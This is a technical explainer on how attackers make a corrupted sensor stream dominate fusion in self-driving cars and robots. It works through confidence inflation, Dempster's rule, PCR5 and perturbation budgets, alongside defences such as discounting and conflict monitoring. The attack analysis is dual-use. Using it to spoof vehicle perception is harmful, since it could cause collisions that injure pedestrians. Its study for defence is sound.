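# How attackers make a corrupted sensor stream look trustworthy to a fusion system

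## How a fusion system decides which sensor to trust

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of a machine's surroundings. Self-driving cars and many drones and robots depend on it. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car that has a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The camera software detects the pedestrian with a probability of 80 percent. But an attacker has corrupted the LiDAR data, and the LiDAR software puts the probability of an empty road at 99 percent. If the fusion software favors the more certain sensor, the car drives on.

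Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025) quotes a post in which Musk, Tesla's chief executive, asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Tesla had already removed radar from its cars and now relies on cameras. Waymo's driverless taxis use several types of sensor, which its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls indispensable: LiDAR for geometry, cameras for signs and traffic lights, and radar for speed and for visibility in rain, fog or dust. The entrepreneur Amir Husain, whom Electrek also quotes, replied to Musk that every sensor has a margin of error and that fusion reduces it. This is right for random errors, which partly cancel when a system averages them. But an attacker chooses the error, so Musk's question is fair when a sensor may be under attack, whether or not removing radar is the right answer.

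### Where the streams meet

A stream is the data from one sensor, camera view or cooperating vehicle before the system combines it with the others. The fusion rule is the formula or network that combines the streams. Engineers usually classify fusion rules by how much processing each stream goes through before fusion.

Early fusion joins raw measurements or low-level features and processes them together, for example by giving each LiDAR point the color of the matching camera pixel. In intermediate fusion, a separate neural network first turns each sensor's data into features (arrays of numbers that describe the scene), and the system then merges the features. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes the most common shared format for these features, a bird's-eye-view grid, which is a map of the ground from above that camera, LiDAR and radar can all fill in. In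 late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, which outputs boxes around objects with a confidence score for each box, and the system merges these outputs. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, gives a typical rule for late fusion, in which the system projects the LiDAR box onto the camera image and treats two boxes as one object if they overlap by more than a set threshold.

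The same levels apply when vehicles share data with each other (*Extended Visibility of Autonomous Vehicles via Optimized Cooperative Perception under Imperfect Communication*, 2025). Late fusion is attractive because sending a list of bounding boxes takes far less bandwidth than sending raw point clouds.

The level at which a system fuses its data determines what an attacker can manipulate. A late-fusion system receives a few numbers per object from each stream, including an explicit confidence score. An early-fusion system has no separate LiDAR result to score, so the influence of the LiDAR data depends on the weights of the joint network. Outsiders can't easily tell where a commercial system falls between early and late fusion. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned encoder that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time, but doesn't explain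 how the encoder balances them. Most public evidence therefore concerns research models.

### Why designers let the weights change

A stream's fusion weight is its share of influence on the fused output for a given input. The simplest choice is a fixed weight, used in all conditions. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) object to this in *MambaFusion* because a sensor's reliability varies with distance, obstructions and small shifts in sensor alignment. *Cocoon* (2024) reports that the best balance between camera and LiDAR is about 7 to 3 for small, distant objects in daylight, and that it differs for other objects and other light. Many newer systems therefore compute the weights for each input. Some use one number per sensor. Others, such as the bad-weather system in *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026), use a map with a value for each small region of the image, since snow on a lens may cover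 only part of the view.

Confidence is a natural basis for such weights. A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own top answer. Its uncertainty is a separate estimate of how little it knows, such as a variance. Lou, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, explain that uncertainty rises when transient interference hits a sensor, so the system can give that sensor less weight. Without a mechanism like this, a broken sensor can degrade the whole system. *UP-Fuse* (2026) describes LiDAR-camera fusion that performs worse than LiDAR alone once the camera fails.

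All of this works as long as the failure shows up as uncertainty, and even accidental failures do not always do so. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026), which deals with clinical data, found that learned weights respond inconsistently to types of corruption absent from training. Lou and colleagues observed higher uncertainty under an adversarial attack on a camera, but that result does not show what happens when an attacker deliberately lowers the uncertainty score.

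### Where a weight comes from

The most direct way to decide how much to trust a stream is to use its own confidence or uncertainty. Lou and colleagues run each input through a detector many times, randomly switching off parts of the network, then average the answers. If the average is spread over several classes, uncertainty is high. Camera and LiDAR uncertainties are on different scales, partly because one detector draws 2D boxes and the other draws 3D boxes, so an additional network converts both to a common scale before setting the weights. *CRUISE* (2026) also starts with an uncertainty score for each sensor (camera, LiDAR and radar), and adds a term for the variance between them.

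In the design by Park and colleagues, features from LiDAR and radar help train a small network to identify which parts of a camera image are reliable. After training, the network computes its reliability map from camera features alone, and the map scales those same features up or down before fusion. This is efficient, and the system improved detection in bad weather, but whoever controls the camera image also controls the only input to the estimate of the camera's reliability.

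Other systems set the weights with a learned gate, which is a small network that outputs them, or with attention scores, which measure how well features from one stream match a query that often comes from another. The inputs to Narayanan and colleagues' gate include the density of LiDAR points, the variance of the camera's depth estimates, the consistency between camera views, and the distance from the car. Their system also weights each stream by the inverse of its estimated variance, so the categories overlap in practice. An attacker who injects LiDAR points changes the point density directly, but whether the gate then favors LiDAR depends on its training.

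Signal strength can act as a weight even when nobody designed it to. A radar receiver typically keeps echoes above a threshold and discards the rest, and a receiver that picks up two competing versions of a signal will often follow the stronger one. An attacker with a transmitter can therefore gain influence by raising its power. Inside a neural network, large feature values can similarly dominate the sum when a layer adds them to small ones.

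Agreement with other streams is different because it also depends on data that the attacker does not control. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sketches an untested check that divides the gap between the camera's and the radar's estimates of an object's distance by the sum of the two uncertainties. An attacker who understates the corrupted stream's uncertainty increases the measured disagreement and makes an alarm more likely.

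The alarm does not identify which stream is corrupted. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing each stream with a prediction from earlier frames. A system that instead trusts the more confident stream has the same problem as in the example of the pedestrian and the empty road. The task is easier with three or more streams, because when only two disagree there is no majority. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues train a network to find the stream that is inconsistent with the others. The network outputs the probability that an attacker has perturbed each stream, plus the probability that all are clean.

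Another approach is to reduce overconfidence in individual streams. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) considers a case much like the opening one, in which corrupted audio yields a confident wrong answer and clear video yields the right one. It adds a training penalty whenever a single stream's confidence exceeds that of the fused output. This should help with the kinds of error that appear in training, but an attacker can look for others.

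### What the attacker knows and can change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between. The white-box category also includes adaptive attacks, which attackers design around a known defense.

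An attacker may know the LiDAR detector well, perhaps because its code is public, but know nothing about the fusion rule. That attacker can make the LiDAR output wrong and very confident, and hope that the rest of the system relies on it. An attacker who also knows the fusion rule can target the fused output directly, whether or not the LiDAR output looks confident.

In the standard threat model, the attacker corrupts one stream while the system is running and leaves the others clean. Yang and colleagues formalize this for a fusion model f with streams x₁ to xₖ and correct answer y. The attacker picks a change δ to stream i that maximizes the model's error, L(f(xᵢ + δ, x₋ᵢ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Here x₋ᵢ stands for all the other streams, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make.

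What ε measures depends on the attack:

- A pixel norm limits how far an image may move from the original.
- A feature norm does the same for the intermediate numbers inside a network, which matters when cooperating vehicles exchange features.
- For LiDAR and radar, the budget is often a number of injected points. Zhou and colleagues count false radar points as a percentage of the original ones, up to 50 percent.
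- For attacks over the air, it is signal power, often relative to the genuine signal.

There is no common scale for comparing the strength of attacks on different kinds of input. Yang and colleagues allow a change of 8/256 to video frames, 0.8 to audio, and one replaced word per sentence in text, but there is no reason to think these changes are equally hard for an attacker to make. Limits on pixel changes are usually meant to keep them too small for a person to notice, while the number of false LiDAR points depends on laser hardware, and radio power depends on the transmitter and its distance from the target. Zhou and colleagues decline to compare strengths even between two kinds of camera attack, such as blur and an extra lens. They did find that their camera attacks caused more damage than their radar attacks, but that result reflects the settings they chose and doesn't establish that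 cameras are easier to attack.

### Three goals and one ratio

An attacker may want to make the sensor stream wrong, to make it wrong with high reported confidence, or to make the fused output wrong. Studies do not always distinguish these goals, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving another.

Suppose the attacker in the opening scene makes the LiDAR output favor an empty road, but with only 55 percent confidence. A system that favors the more confident sensor still brakes, because the camera's confidence is 80 percent. If the LiDAR's confidence rises to 99 percent, the same system drives on. High confidence may not be enough against a system that checks for agreement, since it may slow down whenever its sensors conflict. An attacker also doesn't always need high confidence. If a fixed rule gives the camera much more weight, a wrong camera output can determine the decision even when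 its confidence is modest.

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), another survey of sensor attacks, makes the related point that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm to the vehicle as a whole. In the paper's model, an error passes through fusion only if it dominates the other inputs. Even then, it must get through the software that tracks objects from frame to frame and plans the car's path before it can cause a collision.

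The extra cost of trust compares the budget for making the fused output wrong with the budget for making the attacked stream wrong on its own:

extra cost of trust = ε(fused output wrong) / ε(stream alone wrong)

If a change of 4 brightness levels per pixel makes the camera detector miss a pedestrian, and a change of 6 makes the fused system miss the same pedestrian, the extra cost of trust is 6/4, or 1.5. At a value of 1, the attacker needs no larger change to fool the fused system than to fool the camera detector alone. The value can fall below 1 if the fused model is more fragile than the single-sensor one. It has no upper limit, since the clean streams may protect the output whatever the attacker does to the corrupted one.

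Both budgets are in the same unit, so their ratio has no unit and can be used to compare a camera attack with a radio attack. The ratio still depends on the scale used. Doubling a radio signal's amplitude quadruples its power, so an attack with a ratio of 2 in amplitude has a ratio of 4 in power. Both budgets must also refer to the same mistake and the same success rate. Early fusion has no stand-alone stream output to attack, so researchers have to train a separate single-sensor model for comparison, and the ratio then partly reflects differences between the two models.

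The ratio might not exceed 1. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, found that camera-LiDAR fusion is usually more robust than single-sensor networks to attacks on one sensor, whereas Yang and colleagues found that one perturbed stream can outweigh two clean ones. However, Yang and colleagues fixed the attack budget and measured the damage, while calculating how much more budget an attacker needs to gain the system's trust requires fixing the damage and finding the budget.

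## What the arithmetic of fusion gives to an overconfident source

How much an attacker gains from false certainty depends on the fusion rule. For the common hand-designed rules, a short calculation gives the gain, taking the attacked stream's output as given. These calculations therefore show how far the attacker must change that output, in meters or probabilities, but not how much they must change the pixels or laser points to do so.

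### Averaging two distances

Suppose a camera places an obstacle 40 m ahead, which is correct, and a corrupted LiDAR places it at 60 m. Each reading x comes with a stated error σ, its standard deviation. Inverse-variance averaging weights each reading by 1/σ²:

fused distance = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the camera correctly measures a distance of 40 m and the corrupted LiDAR reports 60 m. If both sensors report an error of 2 m, the fused distance is 50 m. If the LiDAR instead reports an error of 0.2 m, its weight is 100 times the camera's, and the fused distance is (40 + 100 × 60)/101, or 59.8 m. The fused estimate's calculated error also shrinks from 1.4 m to 0.2 m, so the system assigns high confidence to a distance that is wrong by almost 20 m.

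This formula suits uncorrupted sensors because no other weighted average has a smaller variance when the errors are independent and unbiased and their size is correctly stated. The attack breaks the last two conditions, since the corrupted stream is biased and understates its error.

To move the fused distance to 60 m when the stated errors are equal, the attacker has to make the LiDAR report 80 m, shifting its reading twice as far as the fused distance moves. If the LiDAR's stated error is a tenth of the camera's, a report of 60.2 m is enough. In general, if the LiDAR's stated error is r times smaller than the camera's, its reading has to shift 1 + 1/r² times as far as the fused distance. That factor is 2 for equal errors, 1.25 for half the error and 1.01 for a tenth, so a fairly modest understatement of the error gives most of the benefit. A larger understatement also raises the score in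 Zhou and colleagues' disagreement check, here from 5 to 9 when the LiDAR's stated error falls from 2 m to 0.2 m.

### Multiplying probabilities and averaging them

Each stream may answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, with a probability. Suppose the camera gives 0.95 for a pedestrian and the corrupted LiDAR gives 0.001. One way to combine them is to multiply the probabilities for each answer and rescale the products to sum to 1, which is correct if the streams err independently and both answers were equally likely beforehand (a flat prior). The products are 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095 for a pedestrian and 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.04995 for an empty road, so the rescaled probability of a pedestrian is about 0.02.

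Averaging the same two numbers with equal fixed weights gives 0.48. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes simple rules (averaging, voting and weighting) as the most widely used form of late fusion.

Extra certainty from one source changes the fused result much more under multiplication than under averaging. The camera's odds are 19 to 1 for a pedestrian, and the LiDAR's are 999 to 1 against. Multiplication multiplies these odds, so each further factor of ten in the LiDAR's odds against a pedestrian makes the fused odds of one ten times lower. Under averaging, the attacker can barely lower the fused value any further, since even a LiDAR probability of exactly zero leaves it at 0.475.

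But 0.475 is still below one half, so a system that picks the likelier answer drives on under either rule. Both rules switch to the wrong answer when the LiDAR's probability falls below 0.05. Averaging's limit on the attacker's influence helps if the car brakes for anything above, say, 0.2, or if there are more clean streams. With a radar that agrees with the camera at 0.95, the average can't fall below 0.63 whatever the LiDAR reports. Multiplication can still give the wrong answer, but only if the LiDAR's probability falls below 0.0028, or below 0.00015 with a third clean stream. The LiDAR's 0.001 is therefore enough to outweigh two clean streams but not three.

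Averaging can dilute useful evidence even when no one is attacking. In fog, an uncorrupted camera might give 0.5 while an uncorrupted LiDAR gives 0.999. Multiplication returns 0.999, but averaging returns 0.75 because the camera keeps its full weight while adding no information. A gate or attention layer can avoid this dilution, but it removes the fixed limit on any one stream's influence.

### Evidence in place of probabilities

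A probability of 0.5 can mean that a model has a lot of balanced data or that it has none. Evidential models separate the two cases. For each of K classes the network outputs a non-negative number, the evidence e for that class. Han and colleagues convert these numbers into a belief b for each class and a single uncertainty u:

b = e/S, u = K/S, where S = total evidence + K

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1. For example, a system might have three classes: pedestrian, cyclist and empty road. A clean camera with evidence of 8 for a pedestrian and none for the other classes has S = 11, a belief of 0.73 in a pedestrian and an uncertainty of 0.27. A corrupted LiDAR with evidence of 97 for an empty road has a belief of 0.97 in an empty road and an uncertainty of 0.03.

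To fuse the streams, Han and colleagues use a reduced form of Dempster's rule, the combination formula of Dempster–Shafer theory. The full rule also allows belief in sets of classes, such as "pedestrian or cyclist". The reduced form keeps only single classes and the unassigned mass u:

fused b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (1 − C)

fused u = u₁u₂ / (1 − C)

The b's in the first line all refer to the same class. C is the conflict, the sum of the products of beliefs in different classes. Dividing by 1 − C discards the conflict and rescales what remains.

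Now let the first stream put all its evidence, e₁, on one class and the second put all of its evidence, e₂, on another. There are only four products:

- The first stream's class receives b₁u₂ = e₁K/(S₁S₂).
- The second stream's class receives b₂u₁ = e₂K/(S₁S₂).
- The unassigned mass is u₁u₂ = K²/(S₁S₂).
- The conflict is b₁b₂ = e₁e₂/(S₁S₂), which the rule discards.

The first three terms add up to K(e₁ + e₂ + K)/(S₁S₂). Dividing each term by that sum gives fused beliefs of e₁/(e₁ + e₂ + K) and e₂/(e₁ + e₂ + K), and a fused uncertainty of K/(e₁ + e₂ + K). The ratio of the two beliefs therefore equals the ratio of the evidence for the two classes. With evidence of 8 for the pedestrian and 97 for the empty road, and K = 3, the denominator is 108. The empty road gets a belief of 0.90, the pedestrian gets 0.07, and the uncertainty is 0.028.

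Streams that agree do better than simple addition. Working through the same algebra for any pair of streams gives a compact result for each class:

fused evidence = e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂/K

The last term adds extra evidence when streams agree. Two clean streams with evidence of 8 each for a pedestrian act like one stream with 8 + 8 + 64/3, or 37.3. An attacker needs evidence of more than 8 to outweigh one clean stream, more than 37.3 to outweigh two, and more than 145 to outweigh three. The LiDAR's evidence of 97 outweighs two clean streams, with a belief of 0.71 against 0.27, but not three.

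Han and colleagues obtain evidence from functions such as ReLU, which leaves positive raw outputs unchanged, so evidence of 97 requires a raw output of 97, a large number for a network to produce. An ordinary two-class classifier uses exponentials to turn raw scores into probabilities, so it reaches a confidence of 0.97 when the two scores differ by only about 3.5. This difference doesn't make the evidential model harder to attack, because the scale of raw outputs depends on training, and a small change to the input may change them a lot.

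The compact formula also shows that the rule rewards agreement but does not penalize disagreement. Evidence for an empty road does not reduce the evidence for a pedestrian. It only increases the total evidence, and with it the apparent amount of knowledge.

### Whether conflict raises uncertainty

Han and colleagues list four properties of their rule. The last is that the fused uncertainty increases when two opinions conflict. Whether this is true depends on what the fused uncertainty is compared with.

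Suppose two streams have evidence of 8 each, and so an uncertainty of 0.27 each. The fused uncertainty is 0.07 if they support the same class and 3/19, or 0.16, if they support different classes. Conflict roughly doubles the fused uncertainty, but 0.16 is still well below 0.27. Two sensors that contradict each other therefore leave the system with less stated uncertainty than either sensor had alone.

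The same paper proves that combining an opinion with another one can never raise its uncertainty. The fused uncertainty comes closest to the original value when the two opinions disagree completely, with no class in common. In the attacked example it reaches 0.028, just under the LiDAR's own 0.030. A monitor that hands over control when fused uncertainty is high would not trigger.

This happens because u measures how much evidence there is, regardless of which class it supports. Han and colleagues give the example of evidence of 5 for each of three classes, where the uncertainty is only 0.17 although the evidence favors no class. When equally strong streams conflict, the class probabilities at least show it. The model calculates them by adding 1 to each class's evidence and dividing by S, so evidence of 8 on each side gives probabilities of 0.47 and 0.47. In the attacked example, the probabilities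 are 0.91 for an empty road and 0.08 for a pedestrian, so they no longer reveal the conflict.

The conflict C is a better warning. It is 0 when the streams agree completely, 0.53 when two streams with evidence of 8 disagree, and 0.71 in the attacked example. The rule already calculates C to divide by 1 − C, so a designer can record it with almost no extra work. Like other checks for disagreement, however, it doesn't identify the false stream.

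Another of the paper's guarantees limits how much of the camera's belief in the right class a bad second stream can remove, but it also depends on that stream reporting its uncertainty accurately. The limit is 12 percent if the second stream reports an uncertainty of 0.9, but rises to 98 percent if it reports 0.03. In the attacked example, the camera's belief in a pedestrian falls from 0.73 to 0.07, a loss of 90 percent.

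### Two doctors, and a source with a veto

Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who invented fuzzy logic, raised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, give a version in which two doctors examine a patient. The first assigns 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to a brain tumor. The second assigns 0.9 to concussion and 0.1 to a brain tumor. Each assigns zero to the other's favored diagnosis. The rule multiplies the doctors' values, and only the product for the tumor, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, involves no contradiction. The rule discards the other 0.99 as conflict and divides the remaining 0.01 by 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The result is certainty that the patient has a brain tumor, although both doctors thought it unlikely.

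Since neither doctor leaves any mass unassigned, Dempster's rule here is identical to multiplying probabilities with a flat prior, and it has the same weakness. Small probabilities in place of the exact zeros can produce a similar result. Suppose a clean camera gives a pedestrian 0.899, a cyclist 0.001 and a plastic bag 0.1, while a corrupted LiDAR gives a cyclist 0.899, a pedestrian 0.001 and a bag 0.1. Multiplying and normalizing these gives the bag a probability of 0.85. An attacker could thus get a car to ignore a pedestrian by making the LiDAR report a cyclist, even though the car would have braked if it had used the LiDAR alone.

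An evidential network weakens this effect because finite evidence always leaves some uncertainty. If each of Zadeh's doctors had total evidence of 97, split 9 to 1, the tumor would get a belief of only 0.22, compared with 0.38 for each of the other diagnoses. The tumor becomes the leading diagnosis when each doctor's evidence exceeds 210, which puts the stated uncertainty below about 1.4 percent. The paradox therefore depends on extreme confidence, which an attacker may be trying to produce.

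A defender of the rule can reply that nobody should combine sources in such violent conflict. Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, constructed an example to close off this reply. It uses the full rule, with belief in sets of classes:

| | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| A | a | 0 |
| A or B | 1 − a | b₁ |
| C | 0 | 1 − b₁ − b₂ |
| A, B or C | 0 | b₂ |

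The conflict is 1 − b₁ − b₂, the second source's belief in C. The belief left for A is a(b₁ + b₂), and the belief left for "A or B" is (1 − a)(b₁ + b₂). Dividing both by b₁ + b₂ gives a and 1 − a, the first source's opinion unchanged. The second source has no influence on the result, whether the conflict is 5 percent or 95 percent. Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of the first source.

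That power comes from a veto. The first source leaves no mass on any set that includes C, so every product involving C is zero or counts as conflict. Let A be an empty road, B a plastic bag and C a pedestrian. A corrupted LiDAR can assign as little mass a to the empty road as the attacker likes. As long as it rules out a pedestrian completely, the fused belief in a pedestrian is zero, even if a camera's belief in one is 0.8. The reduced evidential form does not allow a complete veto, because a stream's unassigned mass u remains compatible with every class, but a very confident stream comes close to one.

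Tchamova and Dezert reject one defense of this result, which holds that if the first source is fully trustworthy, C is impossible and the second source has nothing left to add once C is removed. They object that this treats one source's partial knowledge as absolute truth and adjusts the other source to fit. The objection is hard to dispute for a system under attack, since the source reporting absolute certainty may be the corrupted one.

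A new rule can pass this test without removing the veto. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem* (Aragão and Alcântara, 2024) proposes a replacement whose output no longer copies the first source. But it still gives class C zero, so the pedestrian the camera reported would disappear as before.

### What Dempster's rule assumes about its sources

One reply is that these examples misuse the rule. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a software package for belief functions, reports that Rolf Haenni argued in 2005 that the fault lies in how Zadeh modeled the situation. The guide's own model assumes that the first doctor never considered concussion and the second never considered meningitis, so it gives each doctor a separate list of diagnoses and joins the lists with an "or". With 0.99 and 0.01, "meningitis or concussion" then gets a belief of 0.98 and the tumor alone gets 0.0001. This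 is a sensible answer for the doctors, but applying it to sensors requires someone to decide that a zero means "not considered" and not "ruled out", and an attacker can make a stream produce either kind of zero.

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), Glenn Shafer explained what the theory's numbers mean using the example of a witness, Betty, who tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90 percent of the time, so he has a 90 percent degree of belief that it happened. If she is unreliable, her statement is not evidence either way.

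The attacked example fits this story if the camera and the LiDAR are treated as witnesses who are reliable with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.97. Since they contradict each other, they can't both be reliable. That leaves three possibilities: only the camera is reliable (0.73 × 0.03 ≈ 0.02), only the LiDAR is (0.97 × 0.27 ≈ 0.26), or neither is (0.27 × 0.03 ≈ 0.01). Rescaled to add up to 1, these are the 0.07, 0.90 and 0.03 that Dempster's rule produced. Trusting the LiDAR would be right if its probability of being reliable really were 0.97.

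But Betty's 90 percent reliability comes from experience with similar witnesses, not from what she says today. An evidential network calculates its reliability figure from the same input it classifies, so an attacker who changes that input can change both the classification and the figure. The rule's arithmetic is still sound, but the 90 percent in Shafer's story has to be judged independently of the statement, and the network's figure isn't.

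Shafer explicitly addresses deliberate deception. In his second model, a sender chooses a true message, an assistant encodes it with a randomly chosen code, and the recipient tries decoding it with every possible code. The recipient discards the codes that produce nonsense and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Shafer writes that this is justified only if the sender's choice of messages is not systematically misleading. A sender who merely knew the possible codes and their probabilities might be able to choose messages that make the rescaling misleading. A white-box attacker who knows the fusion rule is in much the same position. Shafer accepts that an honest sender may mislead by accident, since she "will not make exactly the same mistake again," but an attacker can repeat the deception every time.

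Multiplying probabilities does not protect a fusion system from an overconfident source. Shafer argues that in ordinary Bayesian updating, accepting whatever information arrives without a model of how it reaches us leaves us open "perhaps even to manipulation by those supplying the information."

The rule also requires independent sources. In a retrospective on his 1976 book, Shafer repeats its condition that the beliefs rest on "entirely distinct bodies of evidence" and adds that the user has to judge whether this holds, because it can't be determined mathematically. Daniel counts the independence of inputs and the reliability of sources among the aspects of belief combination that people often misunderstand.

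An attacker benefits when a system treats dependent streams as independent, because fusion adds a bonus for agreement. If one corrupted LiDAR feeds two networks and the system fuses their outputs as separate streams, evidence of 8 from each becomes 37.3. Han and colleagues' enhanced model has a similar structure. It adds a "pseudo-view", which in the simplest version joins the features of all the original streams, and fuses its opinion with theirs by Dempster's rule. The pseudo-view lets the model learn from combinations of features, but it also lets a corrupted stream affect the result twice, through its own opinion and through the pseudo-view's.

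### What the remedies require

Several methods can change the outcome when the camera has evidence of 8 and the LiDAR has evidence of 97, and each depends on knowing something different about the attacker.

| Method | Pedestrian | Empty road | Undecided | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 | That both streams are honest |
| Discount the LiDAR by half | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.22 | Which stream is corrupted |
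| Discount both by half | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.40 | How far to distrust any stream |
| Conflict redistribution | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.01 | Nothing about the attacker |
| "Or" combination | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | That at least one stream is honest |

Conflict redistribution keeps the mass that Dempster's rule discards. PCR5, the version Tchamova and Dezert favor, returns each conflicting product to the two classes that produced it, in proportion to the beliefs behind them. For beliefs m₁ in one class and m₂ in another, the first class gets back m₁²m₂/(m₁ + m₂) and the second gets m₂²m₁/(m₁ + m₂). In the table, PCR5 returns the conflict of 0.71 as 0.30 to the pedestrian and 0.40 to the empty road. PCR5 also removes the veto. In Tchamova and Dezert's example with a = 0.6 and b₁ = b₂ = 0.1, class C receives 0.49, more than any other option, whereas Dempster's rule gave it nothing.

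PCR5 is attractive for defense mainly because it limits how far an overconfident source can sway the result. Even infinite evidence from the LiDAR would raise support for the empty road only from 0.67 to 0.69. However, the wrong class still wins, and with two streams it takes the lead at the same point as before, when the LiDAR's evidence passes 8. The unassigned mass is 0.008, even lower than under Dempster's rule, because PCR5 returns all the conflict to specific classes. This makes the attack harder to detect with a monitor that watches uncertainty. PCR5 is also only quasi-associative, so the result can depend on the order in which a system combines three or more streams.

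Dezert and colleagues designed an electrical circuit to try to settle the dispute over Zadeh's example. It had one lamp for each diagnosis and two branches whose currents matched the doctors' opinions. With both branches on, the lamps' shares of the current were 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. These shares match simple averaging and are close to the 0.486, 0.486 and 0.028 given by PCR6, a relative of PCR5. They conclude that Dempster's rule is inconsistent with nature. But a circuit that adds currents will match a rule that adds opinions, so the result doesn't show which rule is right for sensors that may be wrong.

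The disjunctive, or "or", rule corresponds to the remodeled version of Zadeh's example. It assumes only that at least one source is right. In the attacked case it puts 0.71 on "pedestrian or empty road" and leaves the rest unassigned, so no amount of LiDAR confidence can produce belief in an empty road alone. A cautious planner could treat that as a reason to brake. The drawback is that agreement no longer strengthens a conclusion when no sensor is under attack. Two clean streams, each with a belief of 0.73 in a pedestrian, combine to 0.53.

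Discounting reduces a source's beliefs before fusion. The standard formula, given in *Theory of belief functions* (Martin, 2010), multiplies every belief by a reliability factor α between 0 and 1 and moves the remainder to the unassigned mass, which becomes 1 − α(1 − u). With α = 0.5, the LiDAR's belief falls from 0.97 to 0.485, its uncertainty rises from 0.03 to 0.515, and its evidence drops from 97 to 2.8. The drop is so large because discounting caps the stream's evidence at Kα/(1 − α), which is 3 here, however confident the stream is.

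If the designer doesn't know which stream is corrupted, the same discount factor α has to apply to all of them. With two streams, this leaves the system much less certain but never changes which stream is ahead. With three, it can change which side wins. Suppose two clean streams have evidence of 8 each and the third stream is corrupted. Without discounting, the attacker wins with any evidence above 37.3. If all three streams are discounted by the same α, and α is below about 0.86, the clean streams win however much evidence the attacker produces. The designer doesn't have to identify the corrupted stream in advance, but has to be sure that the attacker controls only one and accept weaker conclusions when all three are clean.

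Choosing α is difficult. A sensor's past accuracy is a natural guide, as it was for Betty, but a LiDAR that has been right for years may never have been attacked. *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead learns the factors from data, to deal with missing views. When a system fills in a missing view with an estimate, the estimate may conflict strongly with the other views yet show low uncertainty, much like a corrupted stream. The paper gives an example with five sources, three of which favor class A, and reports a fused result in which class C leads with 0.39. This appears to be an arithmetic error, since Dempster's rule applied to the same inputs gives A 0.89. The agreement bonus protects a majority well against moderately confident dissenters, and the reason to discount is the risk of dissenters far more confident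 than those in the example. Factors learned from filled-in data reflect how such estimates tend to fail, and an attacker who knows the factors can look for errors to which the system still gives full weight.

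## How much extra perturbation high confidence should cost in theory

How much an attacker must change a stream's data to get a given output depends on the network that processes the stream. If the change is small, treating the network as linear gives a usable first estimate.

### A linear estimate for one stream

The margin m is the lead, in raw scores, of the true class over the class the attacker wants. Suppose a camera network scores "pedestrian" 4 higher than "empty road", which with two classes means a confidence of 98 percent, and each unit of perturbation budget lowers the margin by g. The prediction flips once the margin reaches zero, so

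cost of an error = m/g

At that point the two classes are tied at 50 percent. To reach a confidence of c, the wrong class has to lead by ln(c/(1 − c)), so

cost of an error with confidence c = (m + ln(c/(1 − c)))/g

Take m = 4, g = 800 and pixel values that run from 0 to 1:

| Confidence in the wrong class | Budget | Multiple of the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a tie) | 0.0050 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.0077 | 1.55 |
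| 99% | 0.0107 | 2.15 |
| 99.9% | 0.0136 | 2.73 |
| 99.99% | 0.0165 | 3.30 |

Causing an error takes a change of a little over one of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, and causing one with 99 percent confidence takes just under three. The required change grows with the logarithm of the odds, so each additional nine of confidence adds only about three-quarters of a level (0.003 on a 0-to-1 scale). Going from 99 to 99.99 percent therefore takes a perturbation about 1.5 times as large, but the result counts as evidence a hundred times stronger under a fusion rule that multiplies probabilities.

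A slope of 800 is less extreme than it looks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude w, changing every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εwn. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an average magnitude of 0.0053 gives a slope of 800.

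The multiple in the table equals 1 + ln(c/(1 − c))/m, where c is the target confidence and m is the margin. For 99 percent confidence, it is 5.6 at a margin of 1 and 1.57 at a margin of 8. If the attacker wants the network's confidence in the wrong answer to match its original confidence in the right one, the multiple is always 2.

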